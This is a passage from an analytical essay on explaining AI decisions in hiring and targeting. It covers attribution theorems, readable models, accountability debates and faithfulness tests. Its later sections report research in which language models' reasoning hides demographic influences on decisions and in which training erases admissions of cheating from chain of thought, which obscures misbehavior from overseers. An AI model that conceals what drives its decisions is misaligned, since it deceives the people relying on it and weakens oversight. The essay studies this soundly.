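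Barocas and colleagues worry most about the power this gives the company. An employer could truthfully tell an applicant to gain experience without mentioning another feature that a court might find suspicious. The 2017 proposal recommends offering several different counterfactuals, which would help. But outsiders can reconstruct more of a company's model as it gives out more counterfactuals, and Barocas and colleagues doubt that companies will accept this.

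In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) formalize the requirement that every applicant who gets no offer knows of some other attributes that would have led to one. They model two versions of a small hiring system in which applicants get an offer if their job field and gender match the recruiter's preferences. Both versions make the same decisions, but one tells applicants the preferences afterward and the other keeps them hidden. Only the first meets the requirement. They prove that software can check this requirement for any system with a finite number of states. A recruiter who rejected women and said so would also meet it, because the requirement covers what applicants know, not whether the reasons are acceptable.

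An intelligence analyst could use counterfactuals to decide what to verify. If a man's score would fall below the threshold without two phone changes, the analyst should find out whether both phones were his. The man will probably never receive the explanation, and a military would have good reason to keep it secret, since it would show people how to avoid detection.

### Training examples, written reasoning and activations

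Other methods trace an output back to the training data. The direct way is to remove one example, retrain the model and see how the score changes. This would be practical for a pymetrics model with about 50 employees as positive examples. An engineer might find that including one unusual employee in the training data caused an applicant's low score. For models with millions of examples, engineers use influence functions, which estimate without retraining how removing an example would change the output.

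In both settings, these methods could expose bad labels, which feature attribution cannot. If a person's high score depended mainly on the training records of a few people wrongly labeled as militants, the analyst would have a specific reason to doubt it. However, removing one of a hundred nearly identical training images hardly changes a detector, so each image may look unimportant even if together they determined the result.

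A language model can also write out reasons for its rating of a résumé, which recruiters can use more easily than a list of weights. But the model generates these reasons like any other text, one word or part of a word at a time, and this procedure does not guarantee that they list what influenced the rating. Reasons that the model writes after the rating cannot have influenced it. Reasons that it writes beforehand become part of its input and may well affect the rating, but so may anything else in the résumé. Written reasoning is therefore evidence about a decision, but its faithfulness has to be tested.

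Researchers can also study a network's activations, the numbers its internal units hold while it processes a case. They often use a probe, a small model that predicts from these numbers whether a concept such as finance experience is present. In the two-unit toy network described earlier, a probe could use half the sum of the units to measure finance experience and half the difference to measure statistics. For an applicant with both, it correctly gives 1 for each. But the manager with neither produces the same two activations, so the probe would wrongly indicate that the manager has both.

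Even a correct probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, an engineer has to alter the activations and see whether the score changes. This makes the method more useful to a vendor's engineers than to a recruiter or a commander, who would need someone else to interpret the results.

### What the theorems rule out

Applicants and recruiters often want to know what would happen if a feature changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably answer this. A model with one feature, a test score, illustrates why. An applicant scored 60, and the comparison group is two people who scored 20 and 90.

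| Test score | Output of model R | Output of model F |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (comparison) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 60 (applicant) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 65 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 90 (comparison) | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Both models give the applicant 0.70 and the comparison group an average of 0.50, so SHAP attributes +0.20 to the test score in both. But a slightly better test result would help the applicant under model R and hurt them under model F. The applicant cannot tell from the attribution which model the employer uses.

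The theorem applies under the following assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete, which means the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the comparison cases.
- The method is linear. If a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.
- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's, and some comparison cases lie outside the range that the applicant is asking about.
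- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any of the ways in question near the applicant while following simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Now suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviors, such as "rising" and "falling." Call the guaranteed chance of recognizing a rising model the specificity, and the guaranteed chance of recognizing a falling one the sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

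specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

This result concerns what attributions can guarantee across all models of a flexible type, so SHAP may still point in the right direction for a particular model. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that errors are not limited to contrived cases. For a simple family of one-feature formulas with a randomly chosen coefficient, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 paper by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, overstates the result by summarizing it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, since SHAP has both properties.

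The theorem does not apply to linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again with different inputs. In the example, two extra runs, at 55 and 65, would answer the applicant's question. An outside auditor can do the same without seeing the model's weights, as long as the vendor allows the runs.

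*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) applies this idea to discrimination. The method replaces an applicant's protected traits and their known proxies with values typical of the advantaged group, keeps everything else fixed and compares the two scores. It can miss a proxy that nobody listed, such as the name of a women's college. It also can't show whether a woman would have passed the screening had she been a man, because her education and career might then have been different. Popoola and Sheppard argue more generally that no after-the-fact explanation can certify that a model's reasoning is fair without assumptions about what causes what.

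In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the negative results to other methods, for models that use tables of features. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases more than the decision alone does. For decision trees, which split cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, SHAP is uninformative if the number of questions has no limit, but informative if the recipient knows that each case goes through at most, say, five questions. Gradients are uninformative if they can change arbitrarily fast from one case to the next. Collecting any finite number of explanations does not help.

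Ordinary counterfactuals also fail for complex models. An applicant might learn that one more certificate would have been enough, earn it, and apply again with an extra month of experience. If the model is irregular enough, that extra month could lead to another rejection. A counterfactual becomes informative if the vendor can guarantee that it is the smallest possible change, because the applicant then knows that every smaller change would have failed. In practice, the software searches for a small change but doesn't guarantee that it is the smallest.

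Günther and colleagues set a demanding standard by asking what a recipient can infer with certainty. A plausible hint is enough for an engineer looking for bugs, but an applicant who plans to spend a year on a certificate needs more certainty. They recommend accompanying an explanation with information about how complex or stable the model is.

Caraker and colleagues prove a different limit, which applies when two features are strongly correlated. If equally good models rank the two features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stay the same after retraining, and order every feature without ties. Among the models compared earlier, for example, one used only years since graduation and another only years of experience, so a ranking that fits one must be wrong about the other. Caraker and colleagues verified their proof with the proof checker Lean. *All Explanations are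 Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) also found that SHAP explanations differ among accurate models.

Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions of 25 or more models and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. An employer could do this before choosing a model, to learn which reasons are stable across models. But the employer then uses only one model to reject an applicant, and the average may not describe that model.

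The most general of these results comes from Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They consider explanations so complete that someone could calculate the model's behavior from them, and prove that, apart from small terms,

average surprise + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the task

Surprise is low when the model gives high probability to the right outputs. The complexity of the task is the average length of the shortest computer program that produces the right output from the input. If that average is 10,000 bits and a good model's average surprise is 2,000 bits, a complete explanation must be at least about 8,000 bits long. For a system that writes long texts, even the shortest complete explanation can be too long for anyone to read. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should expect explanations to remain incomplete.

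The theorem does not support that conclusion for hiring scores. A short program can always produce a one-bit answer such as "recommend," so the complexity on the right side of the inequality is tiny, and the theorem does not rule out a short, complete explanation. The theorem is more relevant to the language models in Maven Smart System, which can help analysts develop whole courses of action.

### Models that people can read

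Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organizations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. A readable model could be a short list of rules, a small decision tree, or a scorecard that adds a few points for each qualification. Rudin called post-hoc explanations "misleading and often wrong" (quoted in Günther and colleagues). An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. An imperfect explanation must be wrong about some cases, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

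Rudin argued that readable models are often as accurate as other models, or nearly so, on structured data with meaningful features, once analysts have prepared the data well. She was responding to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. If many different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them may well be simple. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that an accurate one exists for a given job, so an employer would have to build one and compare its accuracy.

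For hiring, the argument is strongest when applicants fill in a form. A scorecard could give two points for a required license and one for each year of relevant experience, up to five. A recruiter could check every point, and an applicant could dispute any. Free text is harder to score this way. A model with one weight per word is readable in principle, but Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can make sense of thousands of weights. Such a model would also miss similar skills listed under different job titles, which Match Score's language model is supposed to detect.

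A vendor could use a language model to extract a few facts from each résumé and then apply a readable scorecard. Whether this helps depends on whether a recruiter can check what the model extracts. A recruiter can check "holds a nursing license" against the résumé in seconds, but not a prediction such as Eightfold's "title progression." Employers, unlike militaries, can also avoid most of the problem by replacing the résumé with a form.

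Single pixels mean nothing to a person, so a list of pixel weights would not make an image model understandable. Rudin pointed to networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and add up the similarities. An analyst could see that the network matched a vehicle's turret to the turret of a known tank, and could reject a match between two patches of sand. But a neural network still calculates the similarity, so the analyst would not know why it scored two patches as similar. The analyst can often check the result by looking at the picture, though, so the detector's opacity matters less when the image is clear and there is time to study it.

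Rating people differs from recognizing tanks because nobody can look at a man's phone records and see that he is a militant. But Rudin's argument applies more directly to rating people, because the inputs that Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender may use, such as shared chat groups and changes of phone or address, would fit in an ordinary table. A readable score would let an analyst see that a man was on the list mainly because he had changed phones three times, and ask whether he had done so because of the war, though it would not make changing phones better evidence that he was a militant.

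## Arguments over whether accountability needs explanation

Employers and militaries will probably keep using some models that nobody can interpret. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether anyone can properly answer for the results. Some argue that people deserve reasons they can dispute, and that opaque systems cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Others think that good test results, reliable records or sound human judgment can replace an explanation.

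*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) describes a real hiring case that helps test these arguments. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for low-skill service jobs that he was qualified for. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red," the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal agency that handles employment discrimination, but nobody ever explained the rejections to Behm.

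In a hypothetical targeting case, a model gives a delivery driver in a war zone a high score because his travel and contacts resemble those of couriers for an armed group. An analyst with two minutes to review the file approves him as a target, and a strike kills him.

### A right to reasons

Vredenburgh defends a moral right to explanation, which would hold whether or not the law recognizes it. The argument has four premises:

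1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy." They need to be able to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and challenge mistakes.
2. Opacity threatens this interest in powerful institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, which include many private ones.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. Their cost is tolerable.

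Behm's case seems to count against the third premise, because his father, a lawyer, filed a complaint with only the red score as evidence. Vredenburgh answers that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer, and that laypeople often cannot tell what is wrong with a criterion. Someone who loses a job over a poor credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign.

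Vredenburgh limits the burden on decision-makers by asking them to state the general rule and the main reasons for it, say what people can usually do to meet it, and provide free expert help. They would not have to give a full account of the model's calculation. In Australia, a welfare algorithm sent false debt notices to seasonal workers because it assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly over the year. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing how the algorithm had handled their own case.

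A short description of a decision rule is an adequate explanation when it is accurate, but for a complex model it may be wrong about the person who asks. Vredenburgh accepts that the right to explanation sometimes rules out opaque procedures, when the stakes are high, the decision imposes harms or withholds entitlements, and people have no chance to learn how to comply. Explanations can be vaguer for decisions that hand out benefits. A single employer's rejection counts as less serious than a refusal of credit, and Vredenburgh does not claim that Behm's case shows that every hiring decision needs an explanation. But Behm failed everywhere he applied. If many employers use similar tests, each rejection is a better indication of the applicant's chances elsewhere, and the case for an explanation is stronger.

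Vredenburgh does not discuss war, and the premises fit it badly, so the argument does not clearly forbid opaque targeting, even though a strike is a far graver harm than a rejection. Telling the driver in advance which habits look suspicious would also help real couriers avoid detection, and he cannot contest the decision once he is dead. His relatives can ask for reasons, and so can the public in whose name the army acts. The philosopher Seth Lazar's argument fits this case better because it concerns power. As MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarizes it, people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and opaque systems may make this impossible. This argument is more convincing for citizens of the army's own country than for the driver, whom the army does not govern.

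Some philosophers reject the right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

### Harm without a culprit

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Matthias argues that neither has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for it, because neither can predict what it will do. Nobody can read the information stored in a neural network, and some machines go on learning after they leave the factory. Since society won't give up such machines, Matthias concludes, they will cause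 harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

The argument is fairly weak for hiring. The pymetrics models did not keep learning while they screened applicants, and the employer chose which employees the models learned from. Neither the employer nor the vendor could foresee each applicant's score, but they could decide how much to test the models before using them to reject anyone.

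Matthias's argument fits targeting better. He says human supervision fails when a machine has more information than its operator or works too fast to follow, and the analyst in the driver's case may face both problems. The commander who adopted the model is in a different position. Suppose tests show that 95% of the people it flags belong to the armed group. If the commander approves 400 strikes on that basis, about 20 will probably hit the wrong person. Matthias argues that such statistics don't settle who is responsible, since they don't rule out errors. Although they can't establish who is to blame for the driver's death, they show that the commander knowingly accepted about 20 such deaths, and an inquiry can ask whether that was justified.

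The philosopher Robert Sparrow used a similar problem to argue against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it. When a weapon chooses its own targets, its programmers cannot foresee the choices, its commander does not make them, and punishing the machine makes no sense, so Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is wrong. This conclusion does not formally apply to the driver's case, because an analyst approved the strike. But if the analyst had no real basis for refusing, the approval put a name on record while giving the analyst little control over the strike.

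*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't always create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't always a problem when they do. Societies already share the cost of some accidents through taxes and insurance. That seems fair for Matthias's example of a vehicle that falls into a hole on Mars, but less so for a death that an army intended. Accountability in Bovens's sense also doesn't depend on finding a guilty person. An employer may have to justify a rejection and compensate the applicant even if no employee did anything blameworthy. Matthias has also looked beyond individuals, and The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

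### Blame that falls on the operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that the human closest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had changed their job.

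The analyst who approved the strike on the driver could easily end up in this position, and so could a recruiter who followed a red label and later has to defend the rejection. An explanation on the screen would not necessarily protect them and might make them look more guilty. If the software displayed "frequent travel, many contacts," an inquiry could conclude that the analyst knew the reasons and accepted them, even though two minutes were not enough to check whether the man delivered parcels.

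To judge the analyst fairly, an inquiry would need to know how many files the analyst had to review that day, what other evidence was available, and what happened to analysts who refused, none of which an explanation of the model would provide. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, propose joint accountability for AI-assisted medical decisions, partly to avoid scapegoating, and treat explainability as only one tool for achieving it. But when accountability is shared, the hospital, the vendor and the doctor can each blame the others unless someone has specified what each must answer for.

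### Accuracy without explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for relying on accuracy rather than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium works. Plausible theories about why a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong. London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than an explanation, and that doctors may rely on an opaque model if tests show it is accurate for the task.

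London's argument depends on having reliable data on outcomes. A drug trial can show whether patients recovered, and analysts can check a tank detector against known vehicles. The argument gives much less support to models that rate people, because employers and militaries rarely learn whether a rejected applicant would have done well or whether a man like the driver was a courier.

Tests can also miss a flaw in the data. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, recounts an example in which an opaque model predicted very well which pneumonia patients were in danger. Researchers then built a readable model from the same data and noticed that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had done well because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. The opaque model had presumably learned the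 same mistake. London could reply that a trial on new patients would have exposed the problem, but the trial might have harmed some of them first. The readable model revealed the mistake before anyone relied on it.

Supporters of the accuracy argument also need to say how accurate a model must be. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that typical models in use score between 0.7 and 0.8 on the measure that Anzenberg and colleagues used, and they find no easy answer about where the threshold should lie. A model that scores 0.76, as GPT-4o did, ranks an unsuccessful candidate above a successful one in about a quarter of such pairs. An employer may consider that an improvement on its recruiters, but a capable applicant whom the model ranks too low still has no way to show that the ranking was wrong.

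### Records that prove a rule was followed

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing a program's code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They proposed that an organization could instead use cryptography to commit to a decision rule in advance, then later prove mathematically that a particular decision came from that rule, without ever revealing the rule.

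Kroll's method could show that Behm's test was treated the same as everyone else's. In targeting, where secrecy is often legitimate, it could show an inspector that the driver's score came from the approved version of the model and from the phone records on file. But Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that a decision-maker can be arbitrary either by applying a rule inconsistently or by consistently applying a rule with no good reason behind it, like a coach who picks a track team by the color of the runners' sneakers. Kroll's method would reveal that a coach made exceptions for friends, but it would not show that sneaker color is a bad criterion.

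Liability could help with bad rules, because employers who had to pay for every wrongful rejection would have a reason to find out which criteria work, even if nobody could explain each score. But someone must still prove that a decision was wrongful, which is difficult for an applicant who knows only the color of a label and even harder for the driver's family.

### Human minds are opaque too

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives another reason not to insist on explanations. Trust does not require transparency, because people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. A recruiter may not know why one candidate seemed impressive, and an officer may struggle to describe how they recognized a threat. If employers and armies accept such people, it seems unfair to demand more of a well-tested model.

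Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply that a model should be compared with an organization's formal procedures, since organizations seldom leave hiring, credit or university admissions to one person's intuition. They use written criteria, several people with defined roles, and some way to challenge a mistake. Strandburg adds that institutions require reasons precisely because human minds are inscrutable and prone to error. Writing reasons down exposes gaps in an official's argument and gives others something to check, though nobody expects them to be an accurate record of the official's thoughts.

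This is a good description of US targeting, which uses Electronic Target Folders. A folder on the driver containing only "score: 94" would fall short of that standard, however accurate the model. The comparison is less exact for hiring. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan acknowledge that US companies are often legally free to make poorly reasoned decisions, so the demand for reasons has to rest partly on respect for applicants and the importance of a job.

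The reply does not prove that someone must explain the model's inner calculation. An analyst could use an opaque score to decide which files to open, then approve a target only on evidence that is sufficient without the score. The written reasons would then be the actual reasons for the approval. This solution fails for people at the bottom of a ranking, because nobody opens their files and the low score is the only reason they are passed over.

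### What officials and designers need to know

Most of these arguments are about what the affected person deserves. Strandburg points out that large institutions divide decisions among people who set goals, people who turn the goals into rules, and people who apply the rules to cases. They all need explanations from one another. She writes mainly about government agencies, but hiring and targeting divide decisions in the same way.

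The more freedom people have in applying a rule, the more they need to understand it. A judge can apply a fixed blood-alcohol limit without knowing the reason for the number, but to depart sensibly from a recommended prison sentence, the judge has to know what the recommendation is based on. A recruiter who must reject every red file needs no explanation, but also contributes nothing to the decision. A recruiter who is supposed to weigh the color against the résumé needs to know which facts went into the color. Otherwise, a two-year career gap may count against the applicant twice, once in the score and once when the recruiter reads the résumé. An analyst could make the same mistake with the driver by treating an informant's report as confirmation of a score that was already partly based on it.

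Strandburg also shows that much of an opaque system can be explained. Its designers can state what outcome the model predicts, which features it uses, where the training data came from, how they tested it, and how users should combine the score with other evidence. Only the calculation that links the features to the score is hard to explain. She therefore opposes both a general ban on opaque models and a general exemption from giving reasons. She argues that agencies should have to explain everything they can, and that trade secrecy should not excuse them from describing the rule.

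Such a description would have helped Behm by showing him what the personality test was supposed to predict and whether anyone had checked that it did. It would also let a military lawyer object to the use of phone changes as a feature before the model rated anyone. It would not reveal mistakes like the one about asthma, because finding those requires understanding what the model has learned.

### Handlers and practical judgment

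Two papers from July 2026 consider whether the people who use opaque systems can make up for the lack of explanation. Wood compares military AI to combat dogs. A dog's handler cannot read its mind but learns through long training when it is likely to misbehave, and answers for what it does off the leash. In Wood's view, people who use opaque systems should be handlers in the same sense, and should help to train the system, try to trick it, accompany it in the field and help to investigate its failures. Wood argues that this closes the responsibility gap, because it is clear in advance who must answer for a mistake.

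Wood recognizes several limits to the comparison. Unlike a confused dog, a faulty program can run on many weapons at once. Soldiers may also become too attached to machines, as did one who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. A more basic difficulty is that familiarity requires feedback. A dog handler sees when the dog bites the wrong person, but the analyst in the driver's case may never learn that the driver was innocent, and a recruiter never sees a rejected applicant at work. Without feedback, handlers may grow more confident but no better at spotting errors. Making them responsible could then create the crumple zone that Elish describes, unless they also have the power to keep the system out of use.

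Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, begin with whether to use a system at all, and they think the default should be not to use an opaque one. They treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload can exhaust. A commander should hand tasks to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgment for later decisions, and only after considering simpler systems and human subordinates. She must also understand the system well enough to set limits on its use. Someone is always responsible, although responsibility can move from one person to another in this process.

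The default usefully restrains a commander who faces an occasional emergency. It restrains employers much less, because a recruiter with thousands of applications for one job would almost immediately have more than they could judge. The requirement to try simpler systems first has more force in hiring, where an employer can often use a form and a scorecard.

This proposal is harder to reconcile with accountability. Wood and Rebera value good judgment because nobody can reduce it to rules, but that also makes it hard for others to review. If a commander tells an inquiry that her trained intuition favored using the model, the inquiry has to assess both the model and her intuition, and both are opaque. It could still examine her record, her training, and what she wrote down at the time. Wood and Rebera present their approach as an addition to technical and institutional safeguards, and it is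 more convincing in that role than as a replacement for stated reasons.

### Five functions of explanation

People who disagree about explanation often have different uses for it in mind. Each use requires different information, and for some of them a record or a test works as well or better:

- **Contesting** a decision requires the rule, the reasons for it and the facts that the decision-maker relied on. Behm needed to know what the test was meant to predict. Proof that the employer applied it consistently would not have helped him show that it was unfair.
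- **Correcting** an error in someone's file requires access to the input data and its sources, but no account of the model.
- **Preventing** harm requires a warning before anyone acts. Testing can show how often a model fails, while an explanation may help an analyst see that it is failing now, provided that the analyst has time to check and the authority to stop.
- **Blaming** someone fairly requires evidence of what that person knew and could have done differently. Records of staffing, warnings and approvals are often more useful here than an account of the model, though the latter may show whether its designers could have foreseen the error.
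- **Learning** from a failure requires a faithful account of what drives the model's outputs across many cases. It can be too technical for an applicant or a commander, as long as the engineers who have to repair the model can use it.

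## Tests of whether explanations match what the model does

An engineer who repairs a model using an unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't match what the model does, may fix the wrong thing. Researchers can test faithfulness by changing one input, such as the name on a résumé, while keeping everything else the same. If the decision changes, the name made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Researchers can also build a model that relies on a feature they chose, then check whether an explanation method finds that feature.

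### One résumé under two names

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models 111 real résumés of information technology workers and asked whether a company should interview each candidate. They varied only the name and pronouns, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

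Karvonen and Marks tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet, along with four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3), whose activations anyone can inspect. In a simple setting like those of earlier studies, the warnings worked and the gaps between groups were small. They then added text that a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page.

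| Prompt | Models | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| Bare setting | Four open models | Under 2 percentage points |
| With Meta's description | Mistral Small 24B | 11 points |
| With Meta's description, yes-or-no answer only | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 6 to 9 points |
| With Meta's description, reasoning before the answer | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | No measurable gap |
| The same, plus an instruction to accept only the top 10% | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | The gap returns |

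The gaps reached 12 points and always favored Black over White candidates and women over men. Amazon's résumé tool, by contrast, had disadvantaged women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but they stayed about the same size after that language was deleted. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps.

None of the models' written justifications mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks checked by searching for keywords and having GPT-4o review the text. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a setting where it favored Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. On 63 résumés, its decision changed when the name and pronouns did, but its reasoning never cited race or gender.

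In one of these pairs, the model recommended an interview for "Tamika Williams" and called her government experience transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker," who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military. It also held the résumé's format against Baker but excused the same flaw for Williams. A recruiter who saw only one of these answers would find it reasonable.

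A single pair can't prove that the name caused the difference, because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. Some of the 63 changes may have been due to chance. The gap across many résumés is much stronger evidence, since chance alone should favor each group about equally often.

### Changing the numbers inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the influence of race and gender from the open models' activations. They ran a separate set of invented cases through each model and averaged the activations for each racial group. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, which is a combination of internal numbers that varies with race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. During résumé screening, they then adjusted each activation *v* along each direction:

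v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, v·u measures how far the activation lies along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average values of v·u. If the averages are 2 for Black candidates and −4 for White candidates, the midpoint is −1, so the edit sets v·u to −1 for everyone and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. An engineer can learn more about the cause from this result than from the written reasons, because changing the race-related numbers changed the decisions.

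The edit also worked when the models had to infer race. Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymized résumés. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. Removing the race direction, which came from cases that did not rely on these colleges, eliminated most of the gap. This suggests that most of the gap was due to race rather than the colleges' reputations.

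The edit also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. With the company description in the prompt, it raised the share of candidates that the smaller Gemma-3 model recommended from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to correcting bias. But raising one group's rate by 12 points to match the other's would raise the overall rate by only 6, so the edit probably also made this model more lenient.

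A vendor can use this technique only if it can change the model's activations. One that sends résumés to GPT-4o over the internet cannot.

### Influences that written reasoning leaves out

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, instead had a language model suggest attributes that might affect decisions and write versions of each application with and without them. They counted an attribute as an unmentioned influence if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and was cited in the reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

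They applied this method to seven models, using 1,336 combinations of résumé and job description from Karvonen and Marks's data. Gender influenced decisions in five models without being mentioned in their explanations, and race did so in five. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points and again favored women and Black candidates. One model, QwQ-32B, also favored candidates who knew Spanish, although the job description included no language requirement.

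To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues created 80 test cases in which they instructed a model to be biased. In half of them, they also told it to keep the bias out of its reasoning. The method caught 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic traits far more often than the other models. One race-related attribute appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. On loan applications, its responses called such traits irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention, even if the trait did affect the decision. Their method therefore detects when a model omits a trait that influenced its decision, but it misses false denials, which could mislead an applicant even more than omissions.

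Training a model to reason at length may not make its explanations match its behavior any better. On loan applications, the explanations from QwQ-32B, which had such training, left out as many influences on its decisions as those from a related model without it.

### Training that removes the evidence

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), less faithful. If training rewards or penalizes what a model writes in its reasoning, the model can learn to leave things out while behaving as before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for making this mistake more than once. Redwood Research warns that misleading reasoning could make a model's deliberate misbehavior look unintentional.

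Penalizing the final answer can have a similar effect. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple artificial environments. When the researchers penalized a model for admitting in its answer that it had cheated, the admission also disappeared from its reasoning.

A hiring vendor with good intentions could cause the same problem by training a model never to mention an applicant's age in its reports to recruiters. Age might then also disappear from the reasoning that the vendor's engineers check but still affect the scores.

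The vendor may also inherit the problem from the company that developed its model. According to Redwood Research, future models could pick up misleading habits of reasoning if developers use affected models to start training them. A vendor that relies on written reasoning therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model.

### Re-scoring one applicant at a time

Barach's August 2026 method for applicant tracking systems, which re-scores each applicant with the protected traits of the advantaged group, does not depend on anything a model writes. It measures the shift in the score *s*:

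Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

where *x* is the applicant's real record and *x′* is the altered one. The method flags a decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

Barach could not access a commercial system, so he or she trained simple models on public data. One model used US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, as a stand-in for passing a hiring screen. Altering sex, race and age changed 8.0% of its decisions. In 0.9% of all decisions, the model had rejected someone who would have passed with the altered traits. Reviewing the 5% of cases with the largest shifts would find 55% of these people, compared with 6% when picking cases by group membership.

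Barach also reports that the size of the shift identifies changed decisions with a score of 0.963, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But Barach defines a changed decision using the same re-scoring that produces the shift, so the test does not show that the method can find independently established discrimination.

The explanations are less reliable than the scores they accompany. In Barach's worked example, a rejected woman scored 28.1 and her altered record scored 66.3, about 38 points higher. The explanation attributes −9.83 points to sex, −7.16 to age and −4.52 to race, a total of −21.5, which leaves more than 16 points unaccounted for. These attributions come from a separate linear model that approximates the real one. The attribution formula also appears to compare each trait with the average applicant, while the re-scoring compares it with the advantaged group.

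Reversing every flagged decision raised women's pass rate from 8% to 45% of men's. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and working hours, which the method treats as legitimate even though they correlate with sex.

### Models built to deceive LIME and SHAP

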